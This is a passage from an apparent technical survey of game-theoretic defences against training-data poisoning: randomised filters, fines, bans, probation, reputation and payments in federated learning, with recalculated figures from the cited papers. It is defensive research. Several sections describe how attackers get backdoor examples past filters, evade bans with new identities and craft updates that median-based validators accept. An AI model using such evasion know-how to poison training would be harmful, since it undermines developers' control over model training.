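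4. It shifts the radii in whichever direction lowers this loss, recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

The stopping condition printed in both works would end the search only when the loss rises. An implementation should instead stop when the improvement becomes negligible.

### What the experiments found

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained a support vector machine on 3,220 of them, tested it on the other 1,381, and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. The fixed filter in the table comes from Ou's thesis, which repeats the experiment.

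| Defence | Share of data each setting removes | Probability of each setting | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed filter | 20% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Two radii | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three radii | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

Using four or five radii made little further difference. The gain of 1.3 percentage points from using three radii is about 18 of the 1,381 test emails, and neither work gives a margin of error for this comparison.

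The probabilities also look inconsistent. By the condition above, the mix of two radii implies that a point at the loosest setting does about twice as much harm (1/0.512) as one at the 15.7% setting, and the mix of three implies that it does three times as much as one at the 16.3% setting. Both can be true only if the harm falls by a third when the filter removes an extra 0.6% of the data, so at least one mix is probably only a rough approximation of the equilibrium.

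Ou then ran tests that are fairer to the defender in one respect. The developer sets the filter using a small clean dataset and then leaves it unchanged, so later poison cannot move the centre. Besides the distance filter, Ou tested one based on principal component analysis (PCA), which is stricter in directions where honest data varies little. The score is the model's accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1% of honest data removed, a rate Ou chose for illustration. The last column of the table gives each score recalculated from the accuracy and removal rate that Ou reports.

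| Filter and data | Strategy | Accuracy | Honest data removed | Reported score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | Fixed | 83.5% | 8.7% | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| | Random | 82.7% | 0.9% | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Distance, MNIST-1-7 | Fixed | 91.5% | 0.02% | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| | Random | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| PCA, Spambase | Fixed | 88.8% | 8.7% | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| | Random | 87.3% | 5.0% | 86.3 | 86.3 |
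| PCA, MNIST-1-7 | Fixed | 99.5% | 19.9% | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| | Random | 98.9% | 14.6% | 96.0 | 96.0 |

The reported scores favour the random filter over the fixed one in every comparison, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. But two of the eight scores do not match the figures beside them, and recalculating them would make the fixed filter better in both of those comparisons. A misprint in the removal rates could explain the mismatch, but only the first and last comparisons clearly support randomising. In both, the random filter gives a less accurate model but keeps more honest data.

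The choice of filter matters more than randomisation. When Ou repeated the original Spambase experiment with a PCA filter, a fixed setting reached 88.3%, compared with 86.1% for the best randomised distance filter. Randomising the PCA filter raised its result only to 88.8%. A filter that removes points on which a model trained on clean data has a high loss did so well that, on both datasets, the best strategy was a single fixed threshold.

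Randomising the threshold also doesn't help if the filter measures the wrong thing. Curie, another filter in the thesis, groups the data into clusters and removes points that fit badly into their own cluster. An attacker can pack its points tightly together so that they form their own cluster and pass at any threshold.

Ou and Samavi simplify the game by assuming that the harm from a poisoned point that survives the filter does not depend on how much honest data the filter removes. This assumption could mislead a developer who uses very strict settings. Ou found on Spambase that very strict filters made the attack more harmful, because the surviving poison became a larger share of the remaining data.

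### Adding a penalty for removed points

Ou and Samavi's attacker loses nothing when the filter removes a point. The following extension of their game, which they do not consider, adds a penalty F for each poisoned point removed. Let E_s and E_l be the harm from a point at the strict and loose radii, and x the probability of the loose filter. The two radii are equally attractive when

E_s = xE_l − (1 − x)F, so x = (E_s + F)/(E_l + F)

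With harms of 1 and 2, a penalty of 1 raises x from 1/2 to 2/3. The average loss from discarded honest data falls from 25 to 20. The penalty does not affect points at the strict radius, because the filter never removes them.

Whether the defender is better off depends on the order of moves, as it did for audits. If the defender commits to using the loose filter just under two-thirds of the time, the attacker puts all its points at the strict radius and the defender's loss falls from 125 to about 120. If both sides choose at once and the penalty goes to a third party, the attacker keeps 15 of its 100 points at the loose radius. More of those points now survive the filter, and the extra harm of 5 cancels the benefit of keeping more honest data.

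Another serious practical problem is that the penalty can fall on honest contributors. When the defender commits and the attacker responds by staying inside the strict radius, the filter removes only honest points. Ou and Samavi's mix of three radii removes about a tenth of the data on average. If each removed point brought a fine and removals were independent, about two-thirds of honest contributors who sent ten points each would pay at least one fine. A developer should therefore treat removal only as a reason for a closer check, and penalise only contributors whom that check confirms as malicious. F in the formula is then the fine multiplied by the chance that the check confirms the poisoning.

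### Choosing thresholds by the attacker's reward

A distance filter flags unusual data even when an attacker would gain nothing from it. Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender use any rule and find that the best one depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

In their game, the defender observes an agent, who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user. The attacker chooses a behaviour v with reward R(v), and pays a cost c_d if the defender flags it. Normal users choose their behaviour without regard to the defender, and each false alarm costs c_fa. The payoffs are:

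- attacker: R(v) − c_d if flagged, and R(v) if not
- defender: −(the attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (the share of normal users flagged)

The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users per attacker. The cost c_d mainly represents the attacker's lost opportunities for future attacks, and the defender gains the same amount by avoiding those attacks.

With 20 possible behaviours, the defender has more than a million possible rules for which ones to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only 21 of these rules, each of which flags every behaviour whose reward reaches some threshold. They are enough because the risk of detection in equilibrium never falls as the reward rises, and the defender can produce any such pattern of risks by choosing a threshold at random. Over most of the range, the probability of choosing each threshold is the increase in reward at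 that threshold divided by c_d.

In one of their examples, a normal user has 100 chances to access a valuable server and takes each with probability 0.2. One agent in five is an attacker, who gains 1 from each access. The attacker's penalty for being detected (c_d) is 120, and the defender's penalty for a false alarm (c_fa) is 140. In the game's solution, the attacker always makes at least 23 accesses. The defender never flags 23 or fewer, and each further access adds 1/120 to the risk of detection. An attacker who makes 30 accesses runs a 6% risk and one who makes 100 runs a 64% risk, but after the penalty both gain 23 on average.

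The attacker imitates normal users, though only the busier ones. Over most of its range, it chooses each number of accesses about 4.7 times as often as a normal user does:

((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) = 4 × 140/120 ≈ 4.7

At this ratio, the defender gains exactly as much from catching attackers as it loses from false alarms. If attackers made 30 accesses more often than this, the defender would flag everyone who made 30, and the attackers would have to stop. If they did so less often, the defender would flag nobody who made 30, and more attackers would switch to making 30.

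Changing c_d or c_fa moves the whole range. Doubling c_d to 240 lowers the attacker's average gain from 23 to 21. If c_fa doubles to 280, the defender raises its thresholds and the attacker's average gain rises to 25. Dritsoula and colleagues also find that when the reward is very large compared with c_d, the attacker always attacks at full strength, even though the defender always detects it.

A higher penalty for being detected reduces the attacker's gain here because the defender benefits from the penalty. The attacker keeps its reward even when caught, so the defender would have no reason to flag anyone if the penalty went to a third party.

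Dritsoula and colleagues also tested the value of a secret second measurement, the share of an agent's connection attempts that fail. It helped the defender considerably while the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker learned of it, the defender still did better than with one measurement but lost most of the added benefit. A developer who adds a new check to a data filter should expect a similar loss and judge the check by how well it works after attackers have learned of it.

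### Carrying the result over to training data

This game models the classification of an agent by its behaviour, and it contains no training set or poisoned model. To apply it to poisoning, a developer would have to treat each contributor as an agent and each batch of data as a behaviour. The developer would also have to assume that it knows how much each batch is worth to an attacker, although that depends on what other poison gets into the training set, and that it has uncorrupted data from which to learn what honest batches look like.

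The game assumes that a detected attacker keeps the reward. Of its assumptions, this one fits data filtering worst, because a filter that removes poison before training also removes the attacker's gain.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, drop this last assumption. Their attacker gains U(v) if the defender accepts behaviour v and loses D(v) if the defender flags it, and the two amounts need not be related. With one type of attacker, the defender chooses the average gain G that it will allow, and flags v with probability

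(U(v) − G)/(U(v) + D(v)), or zero if this is negative

At this rate, no behaviour gives the attacker more than G. Lowering G limits the attacker further but causes more false alarms, so the defender picks the G with the lowest total loss. In the filter example, U is 2 at the loose radius and G is 1. Without a penalty, the formula gives a removal probability of 1/2, so the defender uses the loose filter half the time. With a penalty of 1, the probability is 1/3 and the defender uses the loose filter two-thirds of the time. Both results match the earlier ones. Roussillon and Loiseau also treat the attacker's loss on detection as the defender's gain, so their defender benefits from the penalty without having to commit first.

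They illustrate the rule with 284,807 real card payments, replacing the recorded frauds with an imaginary fraudster who adapts. The fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, and blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of it. The bank blocks a €700 payment about 90% of the time when that fraction is 0.6%, but only about 10% of the time when it is 7.4%. By the formula, this allows the fraudster an average gain of about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

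Their method can also handle several types of attacker, and it learns G from labelled examples without needing a full description of normal behaviour. For a data filter, those examples would have to come from a source the attacker cannot poison.

### When the attacker corrupts the reference data

Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, study the case where no such source exists. The defender has a training sample from a source X and must decide whether a new sequence also came from X. The attacker wants the defender to accept a sequence from another source, Y, as coming from X. The attacker can alter that sequence by a limited amount and add fake items to the training sample.

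Here the defender has no reason to randomise. It must keep false alarms below a fixed limit whatever the attacker does, and within that limit it tries to reject as many sequences as possible. For long sequences, one fixed rule does this best against every attack. Under this rule, the defender sets aside each possible set of fake training items in turn, and accepts the new sequence if it matches the remaining items in at least one case. Randomising helps in the filter games because the defender there balances the loss of honest data against the harm from poison, and the best balance depends on the attack.

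Enough fake data makes every rule useless. Suppose coin X lands heads 30% of the time and coin Y lands heads 70% of the time. If the attacker adds 400 fake heads to 1,000 flips of X, the sample contains 700 heads in 1,400 flips. Adding 400 fake tails to 1,000 flips of Y gives the same result, so the defender cannot tell which coin the honest flips came from. Barni and Tondi call the share of fakes at which this happens the blinding corruption level, which here is 400/1,400, or 28.6%.

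Below that level, the security margin measures how much the attacker can alter the new sequence before the defender can no longer reliably reject it. For the two coins, with a share α of fakes, it is

0.4 − α/(1 − α)

Without fakes, the attacker must change 40% of the flips in its sequence, but with 10% fakes it needs to change only about 29%. It needs fewer fakes if it can replace honest items rather than only add fake ones. Barni and Tondi's general formula gives a blinding level of 20% for the coins, although their worked example gives 10%. A direct count confirms the 20%, since replacing 200 tails with heads in 1,000 flips of X, or 200 heads with tails in 1,000 flips of Y, leaves 500 heads in both cases.

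The result covers only rules that count how often each item appears, so a developer who also has records of who sent each item may be able to do better.

### Whether a single training run can benefit

Ou says repeated training is a reason for a developer to care about its average loss. A developer who trains a large model once gets only one draw. Randomising still lowers the expected loss if the attacker must place the poison before the draw, but the actual loss can be much higher than the average. In the example, if all the poison is at the loose radius, the defender loses either 210 or 40.

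The developer can reduce this spread by drawing a radius separately for each point. About half of the 100 points at the loose radius then survive, and they do between 80 and 120 units of harm about 95% of the time. The average harm is unchanged, so a developer who fears a very bad outcome should prefer separate draws if the harm simply adds up from point to point.

A backdoor may instead need a minimum number of examples. Suppose 250 must survive the filter. A single draw for the whole dataset stops the backdoor half the time, whether the attacker puts 400 or 600 examples at the loose radius. Separate draws leave about 200 of the 400, which almost always stops the backdoor, but about 300 of the 600, which almost always lets it work. The better method therefore depends on how much data one attacker can plausibly supply.

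A developer with a trusted test set can instead train one model with each filter and keep the better one. In the example, the defender's loss is then at most 125, the average loss from randomising, and it reaches 125 only if the attacker puts exactly 15 points at the loose radius and 85 at the strict one. This approach requires two training runs, though, and works only if the damage shows up on the test set. A general drop in accuracy would show up, but a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know would not, so randomising is most useful against attacks that the developer cannot measure after training.

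## Responding over many rounds: tighter filters, bans and reputation

A developer who retrains a model every day, or runs federated learning with the same participants for months, can respond to poison in one round by tightening the filter for everyone in the next or excluding whoever sent the poison. The developer doesn't need the power to fine anyone, because a participant who expects to gain from later rounds would lose those gains if excluded.

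### What a ban costs the attacker

Take the honest participant from the penalty example, who gains 8 a round (pay of 10 for work that costs 2). Suppose a gain is worth only 0.9 times as much to this participant if it comes one round later. A permanent ban that starts next round then costs

8 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 8 × 0.9/0.1 = 72

If the developer catches half of all cheating, cheating once costs the participant an expected 36, so they would refuse a bribe of 20 but accept one of 40. The same calculation applies to an attacker who wants influence instead of wages, if one round's influence is worth 8 to them.

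A ban is a much weaker deterrent when the work is about to end. An attacker banned with two rounds left loses only 13.7, and one banned in the last round loses nothing, so a developer should avoid announcing when the work will end. False accusations also reduce the attacker's loss, because even honest participants can't count on keeping their places. If the checks wrongly ban 5% of the remaining honest participants in every round, a banned attacker loses about 50 instead of 72, and about 64% of the honest participants are gone after 20 rounds.

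The most serious weakness of a ban is that a banned participant may be able to get a new identity cheaply. If another account costs 5, the ban costs the participant about 5, and the expected cost of cheating once is only 2.5. A bribe of 3 would then be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

A ban also does nothing to deter an attacker who needs only one successful round, for example to insert a whole backdoor in a single batch. But if the attack takes many rounds, a ban stops the rest of it, even if the threat of one didn't deter the attacker from starting.

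### Tightening the filter after an attack

A developer who can't tell who sent the poisoned data can still respond by filtering everyone's data more strictly. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who gathers a batch of data each round and trims it by removing every value above a chosen percentile. The attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round.

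The collector can trim lightly or heavily, and the attacker can send weak poison, which is close to the honest data, or strong poison, which is far from it. The table uses invented numbers that fit the ordering Fu and colleagues assume. Poison that survives trimming does 3 units of harm if it is weak and 20 if it is strong. Losing honest data does the collector 1 unit of harm with light trimming and 15 with heavy trimming.

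| | Weak poison | Strong poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Light trimming** | Collector −4; attacker 3 | Collector −21; attacker 20 |
| **Heavy trimming** | Collector −15; attacker 0 | Collector −15; attacker 0 |

In Fu and colleagues' payoff table, the signs in the top right cell appear to be reversed, so that strong poison benefits the collector and hurts the attacker. This contradicts their definitions and is probably a slip.

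Their comparison of the one-round game to the prisoner's dilemma fails once the signs are corrected. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being tough whatever the other does. Here, the attacker never does worse by sending strong poison, but the collector prefers light trimming when the poison is weak. They still predict the right outcome. Light trimming would invite strong poison, so the collector trims heavily and gets −15 while the attacker gets 0, although both would prefer light trimming with weak poison.

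Only the attacker would gain by breaking such an arrangement, so the collector has to give it a reason to keep sending weak poison. In a repeated game, the collector can do this by trimming lightly until it sees strong poison, and heavily ever after. With the same discount of 0.9, an attacker who always sends weak poison gains 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, while one who sends strong poison gains 20 once and then nothing. Committing in advance to light trimming wouldn't work, because the attacker would still send strong poison.

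The threat is weaker if the collector sometimes misses the strong poison. If it misses half the time, an attacker who keeps sending strong poison expects 20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 36, so restraint no longer pays. Fu and colleagues prove the general condition. Let g be the attacker's gain per round from breaking the arrangement, δ the part of it that the attacker gives up by showing restraint, d the discount and p the chance that the collector misses the attack. The attacker shows restraint if

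δ < g × (d − dp)/(1 − dp)

In the example, the attacker gives up 17 a round by holding back. Holding back is worthwhile if the collector always notices strong poison, because the attacker can then give up as much as 18 a round before it would do better to attack strongly. If the collector misses half of the strong poison, that limit falls to 16.4 and holding back is no longer worthwhile.

Fu and colleagues call their version of this rule "tit-for-tat", but game theorists would call it a grim trigger, because it never returns to light trimming. Real tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so it forgives an opponent who goes back to cooperating. A grim trigger is risky when the data is noisy, for instance because users add random noise to protect their privacy. If honest data has a 1% chance of setting off the trigger in each round, there is a 63% chance that it does so within 100 rounds,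 and every honest user then faces heavy trimming permanently.

Their "elastic" rule avoids this by moving the threshold a little each round. In the experiments, both sides adjust around a base percentile b, in proportion to a strength k:

- next trimming point = b + k × (last position of the poison − b − 1)
- next position of the poison = b − 3 + k × (last trimming point − b)

With b = 90 and k = 0.5, the two sides settle within about ten rounds, with the collector trimming at the 87.3rd percentile and the attacker placing poison at the 85.7th. The first formula, as printed, sets a looser threshold after more extreme poison, so the threshold moves with the poison instead of penalising it. The second formula is not a best response, because an attacker who knew that the collector was trimming at 87.3 would put the poison just below that point, not 1.7 percentiles lower.

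Some of the elastic rule's advantage over fixed thresholds may come from facing a weaker attacker. In the experiments, one of the fixed-threshold defences faces an attacker who always places the poison one percentile below the threshold, whereas the elastic rule faces one programmed to retreat further.

Fu and colleagues used five datasets, from 600 rows of a standard collection called Control to more than a million taxi pick-up times. In clustering tests over 20 rounds, having no defence worked best when at most 1% of the data was poisoned, because trimming threw away honest data for little benefit. When 20–50% was poisoned, the new rules clearly beat the fixed thresholds, and the elastic rule with k = 0.5 did best.

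The gains were much smaller for a support vector machine trained on Control with an attack ratio of 0.4. Accuracy was 96.8% without poison and 95.5% with poison and no defence. The two fixed thresholds gave 95.1% and 94.9%, and the three new rules gave between 95.6% and 96.1%. The best new rule beat no defence by 0.6 points, or about four rows out of 600.

A further test varied how often the attacker put poison at the 99th percentile instead of the 90th. Fu and colleagues conclude that the attacker gains the most by always choosing the 99th, which they treat as the equilibrium strategy. But they measured how much poison remained after trimming, and less remained under that strategy. Against the elastic rule, poison made up 14.4% of the remaining data when the attacker always chose the 99th percentile and 22.7% when it always chose the 90th. Their conclusion could still hold if each surviving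 point at the 99th percentile does much more harm, which this measure does not account for. The same table also lists average game lengths of up to 25 rounds, although the game lasts 20.

Fu and colleagues take much of their theory from physics. They assume that the two sides' accumulated payoffs obey the principle of least action, which says that a moving object takes the path that minimises a single quantity. But players in a game each pursue their own payoff, and nothing guarantees that their choices together minimise anything. Fu and colleagues use the assumption to derive that payoffs grow at a constant rate in equilibrium, which is little more than a description of a steady state.

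The paper models the elastic rule by adding a term like the energy of a spring, and concludes that the payoffs oscillate. With the sign as printed, the gap between the two payoffs would instead grow without limit. The rules used in the experiments do neither and settle down. The formalism also doesn't supply the thresholds, because the experimenters chose b and k themselves. The ordinary argument about repeated games supports rewarding restraint without any of the physics.

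Even when the threat of a tighter filter restrains the attacker, weak poison gets through in every round. This may be acceptable if the developer only wants an accurate average, but it is dangerous if the attacker needs a few hundred poisoned examples for a backdoor, because it can build them up over many rounds without triggering the tighter filter. The threat also works only on an attacker who needs its data accepted, since other attackers lose nothing when the filter tightens.

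### Random checks and permanent bans

A ban targets only the attacker, but the developer first has to know who cheated. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that can prove who did. It is designed for volunteers or small organisations, called peers, who pool their computers to train one model without a trusted server. At every step, each peer uses a small batch of training data to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights.

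All the data is public and a public random seed determines each peer's batch, so anyone can repeat anyone else's calculation. Repeating all of them would waste the benefit of sharing the work, so the system checks a few at random:

1. Each peer publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the peer changed the gradient later.
2. The peers combine their gradients with a rule that limits the pull of any gradient far from the others. Each peer combines one part of the gradient, and a further test on the results exposes a peer who combines its part dishonestly.
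3. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects m validators and m peers for them to check.
4. Each validator repeats its target's calculation instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
5. If the results differ, the validator accuses the target. All the other peers then repeat the calculation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

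The last step deters false accusations, and honest peers are very unlikely to face true ones. In the terms used for penalties, q is close to zero, so even a permanent ban is below the largest penalty that honest participants will accept.

Some misconduct leaves no public proof, for example when a peer sends corrupted data to one victim and correct data to everyone else. The victim can then eliminate the sender without proof, but only by leaving as well. An honest peer will do this only to an attacker, so each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. This lowers the attackers' share as long as they are a minority. If 7 of 16 peers are attackers and one of them eliminates an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are attackers, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

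The rule protects the model better than the group of peers training it. All seven attackers could sacrifice themselves this way and leave only two honest peers to finish training. If attackers could also return easily under new names, they could remove those two as well.

Bans limit the total damage because every act of cheating risks detection. With n peers and m checks per step, an attacker can cheat about n/m times on average before a validator catches it, or somewhat more if some validators are also attackers and cover for it. With 16 peers and two checks, that is about eight times. Cheating only on every tenth step would let the attacker stay longer, but it could not cheat more times on average. The combining rule and its tests also limit the harm from each act, so there is a fixed limit on the total damage attackers can do, however long training lasts.

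Gorbunov and colleagues prove that training can then reach any desired accuracy, in the sense that further adjustment would barely improve the model. Their result requires that attackers make up no more than about a tenth of the peers and that honest gradients don't vary too much. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of steps needed to average out ordinary noise grows as 1/ε⁴, but the number the attackers add grows only as 1/ε², so they barely lengthen the training when the target is demanding enough. According to earlier work by Karimireddy and colleagues that the paper cites, rules for combining gradients can't achieve this if they ignore who sent each one, because the same attackers can return at every step.

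The experiments tested attacker shares well above a tenth. In one, 16 peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and seven of them attacked at every step from step 1,000 until they were banned. The other peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With the stricter of two settings of the combining rule, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack but one. In that attack, the attackers stayed within the normal spread of honest gradients, and recovery took two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. Without any attack, the stricter setting lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

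The team also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. With four validators per step, the honest machines banned all 31 attackers in 100–150 steps, and the model caught up with normal training about 150 steps later. The team ran this larger test only once for each of two attacks.

These attackers were scripted to keep cheating until they were banned, so the experiments measure how well bans remove attackers but not whether bans deter them. The system also verifies only the calculation, so it stops false updates but doesn't protect against poison already in the shared dataset. A peer who correctly computes a gradient from a poisoned public document passes every check.

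### Making a new identity expensive

The guarantee assumes a fixed list of peers. If anyone can join, a banned attacker can come back under a new name, or one attacker can pose as many peers at once (a Sybil attack). Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period in which a newcomer computes gradients that the group checks but doesn't use. A single missing or false result gets the newcomer banned, and it gains influence only after randomly chosen peers have approved its work T times.

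With 16 peers, two checks per step and a quarter of the peers malicious, ten approvals from honest validators take about 10 × 16/(2 × 0.75) ≈ 107 steps of honest work. An attacker with one computer cannot shorten this by running two identities at half effort. Each would survive ten checks with probability 0.5¹⁰, so the attacker would average 0.002 trusted identities instead of one.

If the participant who gains 8 a round had to pay 5 for a new account and then work three unpaid rounds as probation, being banned and starting again would cost about 29, compared with about 5 without probation. An honest newcomer would also have to work the unpaid rounds, but would still expect to gain about 48 from joining. With 14 unpaid rounds, joining would no longer be worthwhile for anyone. A deposit can also raise the cost of a new identity, and it doesn't waste any work.

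Gorbunov and colleagues present probation as a heuristic and offer no proofs for training with open membership. An attacker can always return by working honestly for long enough, so the total damage no longer has a limit. They suggest making probation long enough for the model to recover from one attack before the same attacker can launch another. In their tests, 10% of training time was more than enough when almost half the peers were malicious, and 1% was enough when about a fifth were.

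### Banning on statistical evidence

When hospitals train a shared model on private patient records, nobody else can check a hospital's update by repeating the calculation, because they aren't allowed to see its data. The defender has to judge an update by whether it looks unusual, but an honest hospital with unusual patients may also send unusual updates. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) therefore matches the penalty to the strength of the evidence.

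In PoCQ, every participant first publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change in each of the model's four main blocks of weights. A public rule then assigns four to six validators to the update. Each validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it has received, and votes to reject it if at least two of the four sizes are far from the median or if the update points clearly against the median direction. The validator publishes its vote with the figures used to decide it.

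Participants are permanently removed only when the public record proves misconduct, such as a copied update or a vote that contradicts the validator's own figures. A rejected update only lowers the sender's reputation, which starts at 0.5. Three rejections in a row from that level lead to a five-round suspension, and each further suspension lasts twice as long as the one before. The participant in the example loses 29.5 from a five-round suspension, compared with 72 from a permanent ban. The suspension therefore keeps about two-fifths of the deterrent and lets a wrongly accused hospital return with its data.

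Abed and colleagues tested the system on images of colon tissue, with unevenly distributed data and 20 participants, four of them attackers. The table shows totals across five attacks. VBFL and LBFL are earlier systems whose validators judge each update by retraining it on their own data.

| System | Attackers excluded at least once | Honest participants excluded at least once | Share of exclusions that were correct |
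|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 67% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 22% |

PoCQ makes far fewer false accusations but misses most of the attackers. The eight attackers it excluded were almost certainly those who used the two crude attacks, adding random noise or reversing the update, since it rejected more than 90% of their updates. It rejected few updates from attackers who used knowledge of the honest updates to craft their own, with rates of 7.5% in one such attack, 5% in another and zero in a third. In the third, the poisoned updates matched the median direction better than honest ones did, with an average similarity of 0.69 against 0.23, so a stricter limit on direction would have removed honest hospitals first.

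The missed attackers did little measurable harm. Accuracy stayed above 76% in all three cases, compared with 77.6% without an attack. But there were only four attackers, and the tests measured overall accuracy, which would not reveal a backdoor. The tests did favour these attackers in one respect, because Abed and colleagues let them see every honest update in the round, which PoCQ itself would not allow.

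False accusers fared much worse than skilled poisoners. When three, six or nine of the 20 participants voted to reject everything they saw, the system removed all of them and no honest participants, and accuracy stayed at about 76–77%. These accusers were easy to catch because their votes contradicted figures that anyone could recompute. A more careful accuser could falsify the direction figure, which outsiders can't recompute. That accuser would be exposed only if the rejected participant challenged the vote and forced the accuser to reveal its inputs.

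The worst result came from combining the two kinds of attacker. Six false accusers joined four poisoners who were using one of the informed attacks. The system removed all six accusers but also suspended four honest participants, leaving four poisoners among ten active participants. Accuracy fell to 67.7%. Simple averaging with no defence had reached 76.8% against the same kind of attack by four poisoners among 20. Bans can therefore help an attacker who is willing to lose some identities, if the remaining ones become a larger share of the group.

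Validators who judge by the median also need an honest majority. When eight of the 20 participants reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. When ten did so, the reversed direction became the norm in many comparisons, the system rejected 96% of honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13.2%.

### Reputation

A reputation score lets a developer reduce a participant's influence gradually. Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, use one to discourage participants from creating new identities. Scores run from 0 to 1, newcomers start at 0, and the system is more likely to discard updates from participants with low scores. A participant with a bad record gains nothing by rejoining under a new identity, but an attacker whose score has fallen to 0 has no more reputation to lose. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019),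 in *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, include a reputation scheme in a system that learns from home appliances. A blockchain records every update so that the manufacturer can trace malicious ones.

An attacker can also build up a good score to offset later bad updates. In the scheme of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, a good update raises the sender's score by half as much as a bad one lowers it. If the system recognised every bad update, an attacker could send one for every two good ones and keep its score. If it recognised only half of them and rewarded the rest as good, the attacker could send two bad updates for every good one. These ratios ignore the periodic rescaling of scores and the credit for passing on other people's updates. A developer who relies on reputation should therefore make a confirmed bad update lower the score by many times what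 a good one adds.

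## Paying and fining participants in shared training

A ban deters only a participant who expects to gain from later rounds. The developer can deter cheating within a single round by paying for good updates, fining bad ones or holding a deposit that a cheat would lose. Any such rule must meet the same two conditions as a penalty. Honest participants must gain by joining (what economists call individual rationality), and cheating must pay less than honesty (incentive compatibility).

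### Paying for updates that pass a test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a payment rule. The server keeps 200 correctly labelled examples that no participant has seen. In each round, every participant spends C on training and submits a model. The server then measures the model's loss on these examples. If the loss is below a threshold, the server pays the participant R and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model.

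Let P_h be the chance that an honest update passes and P_m the chance that a poisoned one does. Commey and colleagues prove two theorems:

- Honest participants gain by joining if P_h·R − C > 0, or R > C/P_h. With their values of R = 10 and C = 2, this holds if honest updates pass more than 20% of the time.
- A poisoner expects P_m·R − C. If the poison raises the loss so much that P_m is close to zero, the poisoner loses about 2, and would do better to work honestly or stay away.

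Tests of the rule used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and 100 participants whose data differed. The malicious participants shifted every label to the next class, so a 3 became a 4. The table compares the rule's final accuracy with that of plain averaging and of Krum, an older defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Data | Malicious participants | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment rule |
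|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| | 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far below the roughly 10% that random guessing among ten classes would score, though Commey and colleagues describe it as near-random. A model that had learned the shifted labels would score close to zero, so Krum probably kept selecting poisoned updates.

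The payments had no effect on these accuracies, because the simulated attackers poisoned their data in every round regardless of what they earned. The server would have done just as well by discarding the failed updates and paying nobody. The experiment shows that 200 clean examples make a good filter against label flipping. A fairer test would have included another defence that uses clean examples, such as FLTrust, which Commey and colleagues discuss but do not compare with their own.

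The financial results are also hard to interpret. Honest participants gained an average of 7.6 to 7.8 per round out of a possible 8, which implies that the server rejected about 2–4% of their updates. But the reported total for each experiment equals this average multiplied by all 100 participants and 40 rounds, even when half the participants were malicious. The server could have paid 50 honest participants at most 20,000, but the reported total is about 31,200. The results include no separate figure for the malicious participants, so they offer little support for the claim that attackers lost money.

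Commey and colleagues set the threshold at a loss of 2.5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so an untrained model could pass. A participant could also return the server's own model unchanged and collect 10 without doing any work. The server should therefore pay for improvement over its current model.

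### When the attacker values the harm

In this game, every participant's payoff is the payment minus the cost, so a malicious participant gains nothing from damaging the model. The second theorem therefore rules out only poisoning attacks that participants already had no reason to make.

To correct this, let V be the value to the attacker of getting a poisoned update into the model. An attacker who could also work honestly is deterred if

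P_m(R + V) − C ≤ P_h·R − C, or V ≤ R(P_h − P_m)/P_m

This is the earlier condition, without a fine, for an attacker with an honest alternative. An attacker who would never do the honest work compares the attack with staying away and is deterred if V ≤ C/P_m − R. The table shows both limits when R = 10, C = 2 and P_h = 0.97.

| Chance that the poison passes | Largest V deterred if the attacker could work honestly | Largest V deterred if the attacker would otherwise stay away |
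|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 960 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 87 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | None |
| 0.97 | 0 | None |

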